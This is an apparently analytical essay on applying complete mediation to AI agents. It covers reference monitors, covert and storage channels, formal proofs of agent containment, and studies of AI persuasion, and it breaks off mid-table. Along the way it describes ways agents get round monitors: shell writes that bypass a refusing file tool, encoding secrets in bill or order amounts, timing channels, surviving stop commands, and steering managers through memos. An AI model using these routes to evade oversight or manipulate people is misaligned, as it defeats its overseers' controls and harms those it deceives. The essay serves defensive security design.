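# Complete mediation failures when AI agents act through people and unmonitored channels

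## What does it mean for a monitor to check everything an agent does?

Complete mediation is a computer security rule that a check must approve each use of a protected resource, such as a file, an account or a network connection, before a program can use it, and that the program must have no other way to access it. Engineers developed the rule in the early 1970s for computers that many people shared. Engineers now want to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that run tools in a loop to achieve a goal. These agents read files, write and run programs, send email and spend money.

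Agents make the rule harder to satisfy because tools are only one of the ways they change things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, lists software tools, communication interfaces, organisational workflows, and humans who act on a system's output as routes to external effects. A fuller list would add the traces a program leaves on shared machines and the physical signals its hardware gives off. A channel, in this broad sense, is any path by which an agent can affect something outside it.

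### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Defences at the time kept outsiders out but did little to stop a malicious user who was authorised to log in and wrote programs to seize control of the operating system. Anderson argued that the defence against such a user has to be part of whatever controls the running of programs.

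The design divides a system into subjects, which are users and programs, and objects, which are the data, programs and devices they access. A table records whether each subject may read, write to or execute each object. A reference monitor compares every attempt with the table and allows only what the table permits. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since a subject that can rewrite the monitor can escape its checks. It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard as the monitor itself. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works or that nothing bypasses it.

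Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the Honeywell HIS 635. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But the check was not always invoked, because a program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or print anything, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had already broken into it several times.

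A current US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, still includes the three requirements in nearly the same words. The limits of Anderson's concept also remain. It assumes that the system can identify its users, that someone guards the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. It governs references inside a machine, and other measures have to cover everything else.

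Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation. It is one of their eight design principles: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply the rule to start-up, recovery, maintenance and shutdown as well as normal running, and they require a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They are also suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since then.

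They also explained why such a rule is hard to verify. Preventing all unauthorised use is a "negative kind of requirement", so showing that a system meets it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. They thought a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat could even do harm if it led people to trust the system around it.

Present-day agents often fail at the level Anderson described. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's working folder, even in the most permissive mode, but that check covers only the file tool. In the same mode, a shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system, can write to the forbidden location under all three agents. When a real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the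 shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Agents' checks are also vulnerable to tampering. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents and found that each enforced its file permissions at the same privilege level at which it processed untrusted input.

Moving the monitor outward closes this kind of gap. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts the whole agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with a few fixed exits, and places the monitor at those exits. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent wrote for itself all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. The monitor adds about two milliseconds to each operation. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, the rate of successful attacks fell from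 47.0% to 2.7%, with no loss of useful work.

That is a strong result for the exits it covers, but Hempel and colleagues explicitly assume that the monitored exits are the only ones. They also exclude covert channels and any harm that the agent's response text does by itself. Every system of this kind needs a similar assumption. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a formal treatment of agents that must prove an action safe before taking it, mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act (the isolation assumption).

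### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic account of what that premise fails to cover. It considers a customer who runs someone else's program, a service, on private data. Ordinary access control can stop the service from reading anything the customer has not given it. Confinement also requires that the service be unable to pass the data to anyone except the customer who called it.

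The service has to charge for its work, and its owner gets a copy of the bill, so the service can encode the customer's data in the amount. If it is free to choose the last three digits, there are 1,000 possible endings, and each bill can carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, enough to tell the owner which of a thousand salary bands a customer falls into. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that getting to zero would take "more far-reaching measures". An inspector who reads the bill sees an ordinary bill going to its usual recipient. The customer doesn't find out either, because a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves no evidence.

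Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

- **Storage channels** use anything the operating system stores that the service can alter and an outsider can read. Files are the obvious case, but Lampson gave a subtler one. Many systems forbid a program to write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service opens a file to signal 1 and closes it to signal 0; the owner's program tries to open the same file and notes whether it succeeds. Two more files serve as clocks to keep the programs in step. The service transmits a stream of bits without writing a word.
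- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. A service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and another program on the machine can read the pattern from its own changes in speed. The signal is noisy, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through any noise, slowly, as long as the service has some effect on the machine's performance.

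Lampson gives four rules for confining a program, which apply only if the program keeps no memory from one call to the next. One, *total isolation*, forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson considered this sufficient but quite impractical, because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor requires calling the operating system. Another, *transitivity*, lets a confined program call others if the customer trusts them or if they are also confined. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it to guard the remaining channels.

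*Masking* lets the caller, rather than the confined program, determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept or decline the job, much as firms do with purchase orders. *Enforcement* requires the operating system to make the program's covert behaviour match what the caller specified, by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk traffic to hide the pattern. Lampson expected this to take substantial resources and proposed a less demanding alternative, which is to tolerate the channel but limit its capacity, the number of bits it can carry.

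Lampson wrote that the number of channels in an operating system is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and that one must enumerate them all and block each one. Two sentences later, he doubted that any rigorous way exists to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Both statements can be true, but only someone who can tell when the list is complete can work through it to the end. Lampson's argument that a trustworthy operating system is possible depends on treating his own examples as a sufficient list, which he acknowledges doing "for the present plausibility argument".

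Better tools have not removed the difficulty of listing every channel. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a monitor for agents into the core of an operating system he wrote. The first version reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. A recount in July 2026 listed 59, of which six reach system resources with no check. Son had excluded timing signals from the start, and the paths he counted were ordinary software calls in his own code, which are about the easiest channels to list.

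Lampson's problem also differs from the one that AI agents pose. Confinement stops information from reaching third parties, but it doesn't restrict what the program tells its caller, because the caller owns the data. An AI agent, however, may mislead its caller. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes an AI that cannot break out of its sandbox, a sealed environment for running it, but answers its creators' questions and might manipulate people into acting for it. Blocking those answers too would leave a system of little use. Total isolation is therefore as impractical now as it was in 1973, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot always use sandboxing for applications in which an AI must act directly in the world.

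### A purchasing agent, and three ways to fail

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent issues payment orders, and each order goes through a gate that checks the supplier against an approved list and the amount against a limit. The agent also writes memos to a manager recommending one supplier over another, and it runs on the firm's server next to other programs.

An output is what the agent emits, and its effects are whatever follows. The payment order is an output. The money leaving the account is an effect, and so are the supplier's hiring and a competitor's lost sale. If the monitor refuses the order, no money moves. The memo is also an output, but its effects depend on the manager who reads it, who may sign a three-year contract or forget the memo. The load the agent puts on the server is an effect that doesn't come from any intended output. A monitor acts on outputs,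 while the firm cares about effects, and mediation can fail at three points between them.

An **unchecked path** is a channel that no monitor covers. The purchasing agent might write a script that contacts the bank directly, or vary the server's load in a pattern that a neighbouring program can read. In the plainest cases, a sound monitor covers one channel but another has been overlooked. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents an authorisation gateway for agents' tool calls. In tests with two agent systems, the model performed the sensitive action through the system's own built-in tools, without going through the gateway.

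With **unrecognised content**, the output does go through the monitor, but the monitor cannot distinguish harmful from harmless. The memo that praises a supplier may be sound advice, or it may omit the supplier's record of late deliveries, or its wording may encode the firm's budget for a reader who knows the code. Payments pose the same problem when the harm lies in the pattern. Kodathala concedes that a sequence of individually permitted calls can still add up to an outcome nobody wanted.

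Hempel and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a system called Kairos. In their example, a web page tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the programmer saves a version of the code. Honest projects install hooks all the time, so the monitor can neither assume the request is safe nor sensibly refuse it. In their tests, a strict version that refused everything its policy could not confirm as safe completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks, against 85.1% for the full system. The full system holds the doubtful change, lets the agent carry on with a private copy, and waits. When the hook runs and tries to send out a secret key, the monitor discards the change. This works because the harm can be detected inside the boundary, before anything becomes irreversible, whereas the harm from a slanted memo can be detected only after the manager has acted on it. Kairos does not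 hold messages to the person who set the task, so if that person is the manager, the memo goes straight through.

An **onward effect** occurs when an output that the monitor approved, perhaps rightly, has further effects through a person or system that no monitor constrains. Every sentence in the memo may be true. The manager reads it and signs the contract on their own authority, and if the payment gate checks the signature, it will pass because the manager is authorised to sign. A monitor that read memos more skilfully could in principle catch the omitted delivery record or the coded budget, but it would not help here, because the harm depends on what the recipient does next. Saltzer and Schroeder described an older form of this problem, which was how to control information after its release. In their example, a taxpayer gives income figures to an adviser and wants to prevent the adviser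 from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They called this kind of control "putting strings on information", and reported that computer systems able to do it were rare and their mechanisms incomplete.

One memo can fail in more than one way, and each failure needs a different fix. If no monitor checks the path the memo takes, the firm needs to add one. If a monitor reads the memo but doesn't recognise the problem in it, the firm needs a better monitor. If the harm comes from what the recipient does with the memo, the firm has to constrain the recipient or hold back outputs that look fine.

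The same distinctions apply to switching an agent off. A stop command controls only the channels it reaches. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reports success and deletes the task from its list while the process keeps running. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them can ask a person to approve an action in advance, and in all five, a second action running in parallel took effect during the pause. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request went ahead before the decision, and none of the 363 that depended on it did. An external gate repaired these faults, but only on the condition that every action passes through it. Suppose the manager stops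 the purchasing agent at noon. Such a gate can hold every payment order that has not yet gone to the bank. It cannot stop a script that survived the stop command and has its own connection to the bank, an order that a supplier has begun to fill, or a colleague who read the memo that morning and is now negotiating based on it.

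## What must be true for a proof of complete mediation to hold?

Khan's gate works only if every action passes through it. Engineers can test that condition, but only on routes that somebody has thought of. A proof could cover every route. It would need an exact statement of what "no other route" means, a monitor able to enforce that statement, and a mathematical model that matches the machine and the people around it.

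### Two runs that differ only in a secret

The standard way to state that one party has no effect on another is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. In a system with high users, who handle secrets, and low users, who must not learn them, noninterference holds if deleting all the high users' commands would leave everything the low users observe unchanged. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write this as a condition on the set T of all runs a deterministic system can produce. For every run t in T, there must be a run t′ in T that has no high inputs and the same low events as t.

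Suppose the purchasing agent's secret is the firm's annual budget, and the low observer is a supplier. The budget is €40,000 in one run and €90,000 in the other, and the agent's other inputs are identical. In both runs the supplier receives an order for €500 of paper at ten o'clock. Each run looks to the supplier like a run in which the agent never learned the budget. The two runs therefore look the same to the supplier, who learns nothing about the budget.

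If the order in the second run is instead for €501, a supplier who knows the code can tell a large budget from a small one. But both orders go to an approved supplier and are under the limit, so a payment gate would correctly allow either. The fault lies in the difference between the runs, because the order would have been for €500 if the budget had been smaller.

Noninterference can also describe influence. If the agent is in the high group and the rest of the world is in the low group, noninterference means that nothing the agent does changes what anyone else observes. No useful agent could satisfy that, so proofs about agents use a weaker form that exempts approved requests. This form states the isolation assumption formally: if everything else the agent does were deleted, others would observe the same things.

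### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies can be enforced by a mechanism that only monitors a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism can base its decisions only on the run so far, not on future steps or what the program would have done with different inputs.

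This puts three constraints on any policy the monitor can enforce. The monitor has to evaluate each run without reference to other runs. It has to treat a bad beginning as a violation even if a later step would have corrected it, because the program might stop before reaching that step. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three constraints are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. One example is "send nothing after reading a file", which the monitor can enforce by recording whether the program has read a file and stopping it if it then tries to send. "Every user is served within a minute" is also a safety property, but "every user is eventually served" is not, because no finite wait proves a breach.

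Noninterference fails the first constraint because whether the €501 order leaks the budget depends on what the order would have been in a run that never took place. Noninterference is therefore a requirement on a whole set of runs, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty.

Engineers can always add another refusal without breaking a safety property, because forbidding more runs never breaks one, but it can break a hyperproperty such as noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that is free to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. If engineers restrict the program to the runs in which it outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret every time. A payment gate could cause a similar leak. If it refuses orders above the remaining budget and suppliers hear of the refusals, they can work out the budget.

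One solution is to enforce a stricter policy that a monitor can check on a single run. The firm could order €500 of paper on the first Monday of every month, whatever the agent requests, which is close to Lampson's masking. This prevents the leak but also rules out every urgent or unusual order. Schneider noted the extreme case, a policy so strict that it permits no runs. Another solution is to analyse the program before it runs, since a theorem prover can reason about all possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider give such a method for hyperproperties whose violations can be found by comparing a fixed number of runs. The method needs a description of the program that supports step-by-step reasoning, and the billions of learned numbers inside a language model support it poorly.

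Kairos is a monitor that holds doubtful actions until more evidence arrives. Hempel and colleagues explain that a monitor that can suppress an action and release it later enforces strictly more policies than one that can only stop the program. But Kairos still observes only a single run, and they concede that it cannot trace data through an agent that deliberately disguises it. Against such an agent, they claim only that every effect passes through the monitor.

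A monitor also cannot stop every action. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The monitor can control the agent's payment order, but it may only be able to observe the manager's signature on a contract. In that case, it can prevent the signature only by blocking something earlier that it controls, such as the memo.

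All this theory assumes complete mediation. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of lecture slides, describes a reference monitor as a mechanism that gets control at every event relevant to the policy. Recent work on agents often states this assumption explicitly. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify how a system should turn approval of one exact action into a single-use permission. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission succeeded. But they state that their rules do not establish complete mediation, because that depends on whether the installed system has other routes to the same effect.

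### A proof for every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, sets out what the installed system would have to guarantee. The parties write a contract in a formal language, with clauses such as "never commit more than €2,000". The agent must attach to every tool call a proof that the contract will continue to hold. A gate called the Airlock determines what must be proved, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

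Each tool has a model, D, of every state the system might pass through while the tool runs, including changes that outsiders make. Write C(s) for "state s obeys the contract". A call with input i from state s is admissible if two things hold:

- D allows at least one state s′ for that call.
- C(s′) is true for every s′ that D allows.

Without the first condition, a call that the model does not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. The agent may see only part of the state, so its proof must work for every compliant state consistent with what it sees. The proof must also allow for changes while the Airlock checks it. Ciliberto and colleagues prove from these rules, and some assumptions about the Airlock and the tool models, that the contract holds at every instant once it has started, whatever the agent requests. They provide a version of the theory in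 Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

At this point the theorem is about records. A ledger can obey a €2,000 limit while the bank account does not. To connect the two, let ρ(w, s) mean that the record s is a valid description of the world w, and let Safe(w) be the protection that the parties want. Two assumptions make the connection:

- **Fidelity.** The record describes the world when the contract starts, and it continues to do so at every moment while the tools and the Airlock run.
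- **Adequacy.** If ρ(w, s) and C(s) both hold, then Safe(w) holds.

The world-safety theorem then follows. From the start of the contract until it closes, the record complies with the contract and describes the world at every instant. Any world that a compliant record describes is safe, so the world is safe throughout that period. The theorem also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models cover everything the tools can do (coverage), that the Airlock starts and maintains the contract correctly, and that the Airlock's software runs as specified.

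None of this yet deals with an agent that acts on its own. A tool's model has to cover everything that might happen while the tool runs, and if the agent has its own connection to the bank, its payments are among those things. The isolation assumption removes them. The agent acts only through requests that the Airlock has selected, and this has three parts:

1. Nothing else the agent does, through any channel, changes the world, the record or the internal workings of a running tool.
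2. A tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed when the call began.
3. What happens during the call depends on the current world and record, the tool's internal state and that input. It does not depend on what the agent is computing.

With isolation in place, engineers can study each tool with the agent's processes switched off, and their conclusions hold for every agent, including a hostile one. The proof resembles Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference. It takes a run that includes the agent, removes the agent's own steps one by one, and shows that the world, the record and the tool still reach the same state.

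Ciliberto and colleagues suggest achieving isolation with a sandbox that has no access to the Airlock's files or credentials, and no network connection except to the company that runs the model, if the contract allows it. Whether this is enough depends on what the parties count as part of the world. A sandboxed agent still affects how busy the server's processor is, and a neighbouring program may be able to detect this through changes in its own speed. If the world in the theorem includes that speed, an ordinary sandbox does not satisfy the first part of isolation. Otherwise the theorem can still hold, but it does not cover this covert channel. The model company also receives whatever the agent sends it, so if the contract promises confidentiality, the parties must either treat the company as a permitted recipient or run the model somewhere else.

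### A ledger that stays ahead of the bank

Ciliberto and colleagues apply the theorem to a payment ledger. Suppose the purchasing agent has a budget of €2,000 and pays through a provider that can cap each payment. Before it sends a payment instruction, the Airlock reserves the full amount in its ledger. After two payments, the accounts might look like this:

| Payment | Reserved in the ledger | Provider's cap | Charged so far |
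|---|---|---|---|
| Printer | €900 | €900 | €870 |
| Paper | €700 | €700 | €0 |
| Total | €1,600 | €1,600 | €870 |

Each payment's charge is at most its cap, and its cap is at most its reservation, so total charges are at most total reservations. The contract requires total reservations to be at most the budget. In this example, charges total €870, reservations total €1,600, and the budget is €2,000.

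If the agent now asks to spend €500 on toner, reservations would reach €2,100. The statement the agent has to prove is false, so the Airlock refuses, even though only €870 has left the account. The Airlock would allow a request for €400, which brings the total to exactly €2,000. A ledger that counted only receipts would have shown €870 and allowed a payment of €1,100, after which charges could have reached €900 + €700 + €1,100 = €2,700.

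The ledger stays faithful under two conditions. First, only the Airlock's own routines may issue payment instructions, they must record each instruction in the ledger before issuing it, and nobody may remove or reduce an entry. Engineers can verify the code for this and keep the payment credentials where the agent cannot reach them. Second, the provider must never charge more than the cap, fees included, or accept a charge without an instruction. The parties cannot prove this themselves, so they need evidence from the provider or have to accept the risk. If the provider's rules let charges exceed a cap by 5%, the ledger has to reserve €945 for the printer.

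The protection can also continue after the contract ends. Even after the Airlock has shut down, late charges still fit within the reservations if nobody issues new instructions and the provider keeps to its caps.

### When one action escapes the gate

Suppose the agent can pay without the Airlock. The ledger shows €2,000 reserved, the provider has charged €1,900, and the agent sends another €600 directly from the same account, bringing spending to €2,500. The theorem's conclusion is now false, so at least one of its assumptions must be false too. Ciliberto and colleagues show that what happens to the record determines which assumption fails.

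If the ledger still shows €2,000, it satisfies the contract but no longer matches the account, so fidelity has failed. An accountant may find the discrepancy that evening, but the guarantee was supposed to hold at every instant.

If the ledger changes to show the extra payment, it records €2,600 and breaks the contract. Either the models did not allow for this change, in which case coverage has failed, or they did, in which case the operation that was running could never have been proved safe. Engineers might try to fix the proof by modelling everything an unconfined agent could do, but the gate would then have to refuse any call during which a breach was possible, which could be every call. The Airlock's maintenance routine, which has to preserve the contract between calls, could also fail its requirement.

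The last possibility is to say that the ledger was only meant to list payments made through the Airlock, so a ledger showing €2,000 is still accurate. This preserves fidelity but loses adequacy, because a compliant ledger no longer implies that the account is within budget.

The proof can still hold when an agent has an extra route. Ciliberto and colleagues allow an agent to keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything the agent could do there and none of those actions would break the contract. For example, an agent with a €100 prepaid card would be acceptable if the ledger reserved that €100 from the start.

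### When the manager pays

Ciliberto and colleagues do not discuss an agent that achieves its goals by persuading people, so applying their theorem to the purchasing agent's memo goes beyond what they prove. Their model of a sending tool records which documents have gone to which people, and it permits a message if the document and recipient are on an approved list. The memo to the manager is on the list, so the Airlock delivers it. The manager reads it, is convinced, and pays the supplier a €5,000 deposit from a departmental account that the Airlock does not control.

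All three parts of isolation hold. The agent did nothing except make an approved request. The sending tool received only the memo and the address. What happened next depended on the memo and the manager, not on the agent's later computation. In the terms of the purchasing example, this is an onward effect with no unchecked path.

Whether the theorem still protects the firm depends on what "safe" meant. If it meant that the agent's own account stays within €2,000, the guarantee still holds but doesn't cover the deposit. If it meant that the firm's total spending stays under a limit, the proof has failed in one of the ways just described. Either the ledger was meant to cover all spending and is now wrong, or it covered only the agent's payments and was never adequate.

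The firm could try to include the manager in the model. Suppose the monthly limit on spending is €60,000, the firm has already committed €20,000, and the manager may sign for up to €50,000. If the model assumes the manager may do anything within that authority, total spending could reach €70,000, so the agent cannot prove any memo safe. The manager could spend the €50,000 without reading a memo, so nobody could guarantee the limit even with the agent switched off.

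To let memos through, the model would need a narrower claim, such as "no memo will lead this manager to pay more than €1,000". This has the same form as the condition on the payment provider, but the provider has software that rejects charges over the cap, and nothing comparable holds the manager to €1,000. The claim also has to be true for every memo the agent might write, including the most persuasive one, so observing how managers respond to ordinary memos would not establish it. Switching off the agent's processes does not help, because the memo is the tool's input and stays in the analysis.

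A better repair is to put the limit on the account. If the bank requires a second signature above €1,000, the claim holds however persuasive the memo is, at least for a single payment and provided the agent does not also persuade the second signatory. Ciliberto and colleagues call this protection custody, meaning complete mediation applied to the resource rather than to the agent. Custody suits money because a bank can lock an account, but it is hard to see what could protect a colleague's opinion of a supplier in the same way.

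Persuasion can also affect decisions inside the gate. Some clauses need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties may appoint an expert to decide these, perhaps a language model with a fixed prompt. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that somebody could write a description that wins a good rating without describing a good hotel. The record would correctly show which expert gave the rating, and a proof that relied on the rating would pass.

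### Is containment incomputable?

A more general objection is that no monitor could identify which actions are harmful, even with a perfect model of the world. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) make this argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* about superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They assume that such an agent could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating the agent, which they argue is infeasible in theory as well as in practice.

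No procedure can determine for every program whether it will cause harm, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. Given any program Q that does nothing harmful while it runs, we can build a new program that runs Q and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if Q finishes, so a procedure that always detected harm would also determine whether Q finishes.

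This rules out a monitor that permits every safe program and refuses every harmful one, but not a monitor that refuses every harmful program and some safe ones too. Such a monitor can require a proof that the harmful step in the program built from Q never runs, and refuse the program if no proof is supplied, so it never has to determine whether Q finishes.

Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no general procedure can decide every statement their contracts might produce. The agent has to find the proof, and their Airlock only checks its steps, which is far easier. Each proof concerns a single call, so nobody has to predict everything the agent might do later. The rule that no call runs without an accepted proof is a safety property, so a monitor watching one run can enforce it.

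*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that they can completely verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. Yampolskiy considers self-improving superintelligence the hard case, and partial safety inadequate when human survival is at stake. The refusal strategy partly answers this concern because its guarantee is complete within the model, but it doesn't help if the model leaves something out.

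Refusal can block legitimate work. The strict version of Kairos, which refused anything its policy could not confirm, completed fewer than half of legitimate tasks. A proof can also arrive too late, since the Airlock accepts it only for a limited number of control steps. Refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the agent has started computing jobs that cost €2 a minute and take up to five minutes to stop. If the bill is already €80, a check against a €100 limit must count €80 + 5 × €2 = €90 as spent, or there may not be enough left to pay for stopping. Ciliberto and colleagues build this reserve into the contract, and the Airlock can stop the jobs without waiting for the agent.

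The incomputability result is therefore less damaging to complete mediation than the title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper suggests. A monitor can refuse all memos without solving the halting problem. The more serious difficulty is that to approve one, it needs a premise about readers that is both true and strong enough to support a proof.

### How much of this do current agents have?

Most agents in use today do not meet even the software assumptions. Li and colleagues, who tested the three coding agents described earlier, also compared agents in general with operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Starting from the textbooks let them record protections that agents lack entirely, which a list of known attacks could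 have missed.

Li and colleagues sorted the mechanisms into five categories. Only 11 carried over intact. Another 65 (56%) were missing, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels, resource limits, reversible transactions and tamper-proof audit records. The other 40 were degraded, altered or new. "Degraded" means the function exists but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on an incomplete check. They used Anderson's three requirements to separate degraded mechanisms from intact ones, and found that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of the three.

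Several of the gaps correspond to assumptions in the world-safety theorem. The agent must not be able to change the ledger's entries, but Li and colleagues found that agents write their own audit logs. A contract with a deadline needs a reliable clock, and agents have no clock they can trust. Li and colleagues list both among five problems for which no existing operating-system defence transfers. Isolation also needs a boundary between the agent and whatever checks it, but by default everything the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

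Thirteen experiments on the three coding agents covered 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict from missing to degraded for two. They reasonably support the map, although the other 91 verdicts are based on documents and judgement. The count of 65 is also a poor measure of danger, because it counts a minor scheduling feature the same as a privilege boundary, and the experiments tested whether boundaries hold rather than how often attacks succeed.

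Mediation can still be possible when an agent lacks internal protections. A monitor outside the agent can treat everything inside as untrusted, as Kairos does, and the Airlock also keeps the ledger and credentials outside. This seems a more promising way to meet the theorem's software assumptions than waiting for agents to acquire 65 missing mechanisms. However, it would still not mediate the actions of the manager who acts on a memo. Li and colleagues mapped what an agent's software does to files, processes, memory, networks and extensions, and operating-system textbooks have no mechanism for controlling what people do with what they read.

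## How far can an agent steer its readers, and can a monitor stop it?

To approve a memo, a gate needs a premise about how readers respond to memos. Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how strongly text from a language model influences people. Their averages cannot establish the upper limit that a proof would need, but they roughly indicate how much influence an ordinary text channel has.

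### What would a monitor have to recognise?

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to worsen people's decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief.

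Suppose the purchasing agent wants the manager to sign with a particular supplier. Saying "Its price is 8% below the next quote" is rational persuasion if the figure is right. Saying "You will look foolish if you let this one go" is manipulation because it plays on the manager's fear of embarrassment, even though it creates no false belief about the supplier. Saying "It has never missed a delivery" is deception if the supplier's record shows late deliveries.

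This definition of manipulation depends on an output's likely effect, so a monitor doesn't have to work out what the model intended. But it does need information that isn't in the text. It has to know what decision the reader is making to tell whether a fact is relevant, what is true to tell whether a statement misrepresents anything, and enough about the reader to tell whether the statement degrades their judgement. For example, a reminder that an offer ends on Friday helps a manager who forgot the date, but puts pressure on one who needs another week to check references.

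El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body. They also note that rational persuasion can do harm. Good arguments might convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal when nobody has mentioned the child's allergy. A filter that removed all manipulation would let that advice through.

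### How far do people move?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

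The most effective of eight instructions was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and made a small one at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

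A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with skilled human persuaders. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Among people who had opposed the statement under discussion, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human,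 depending on the group of human persuaders.

Much of the models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training with the AI that had beaten them. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Readers' sense that the other party had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation.

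Both sets of experiments mostly measured opinions, but the second also tested donations. Participants talked with either a model or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The model increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

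A shopping experiment is closer to the purchasing agent's memo. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that actually were, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

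| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
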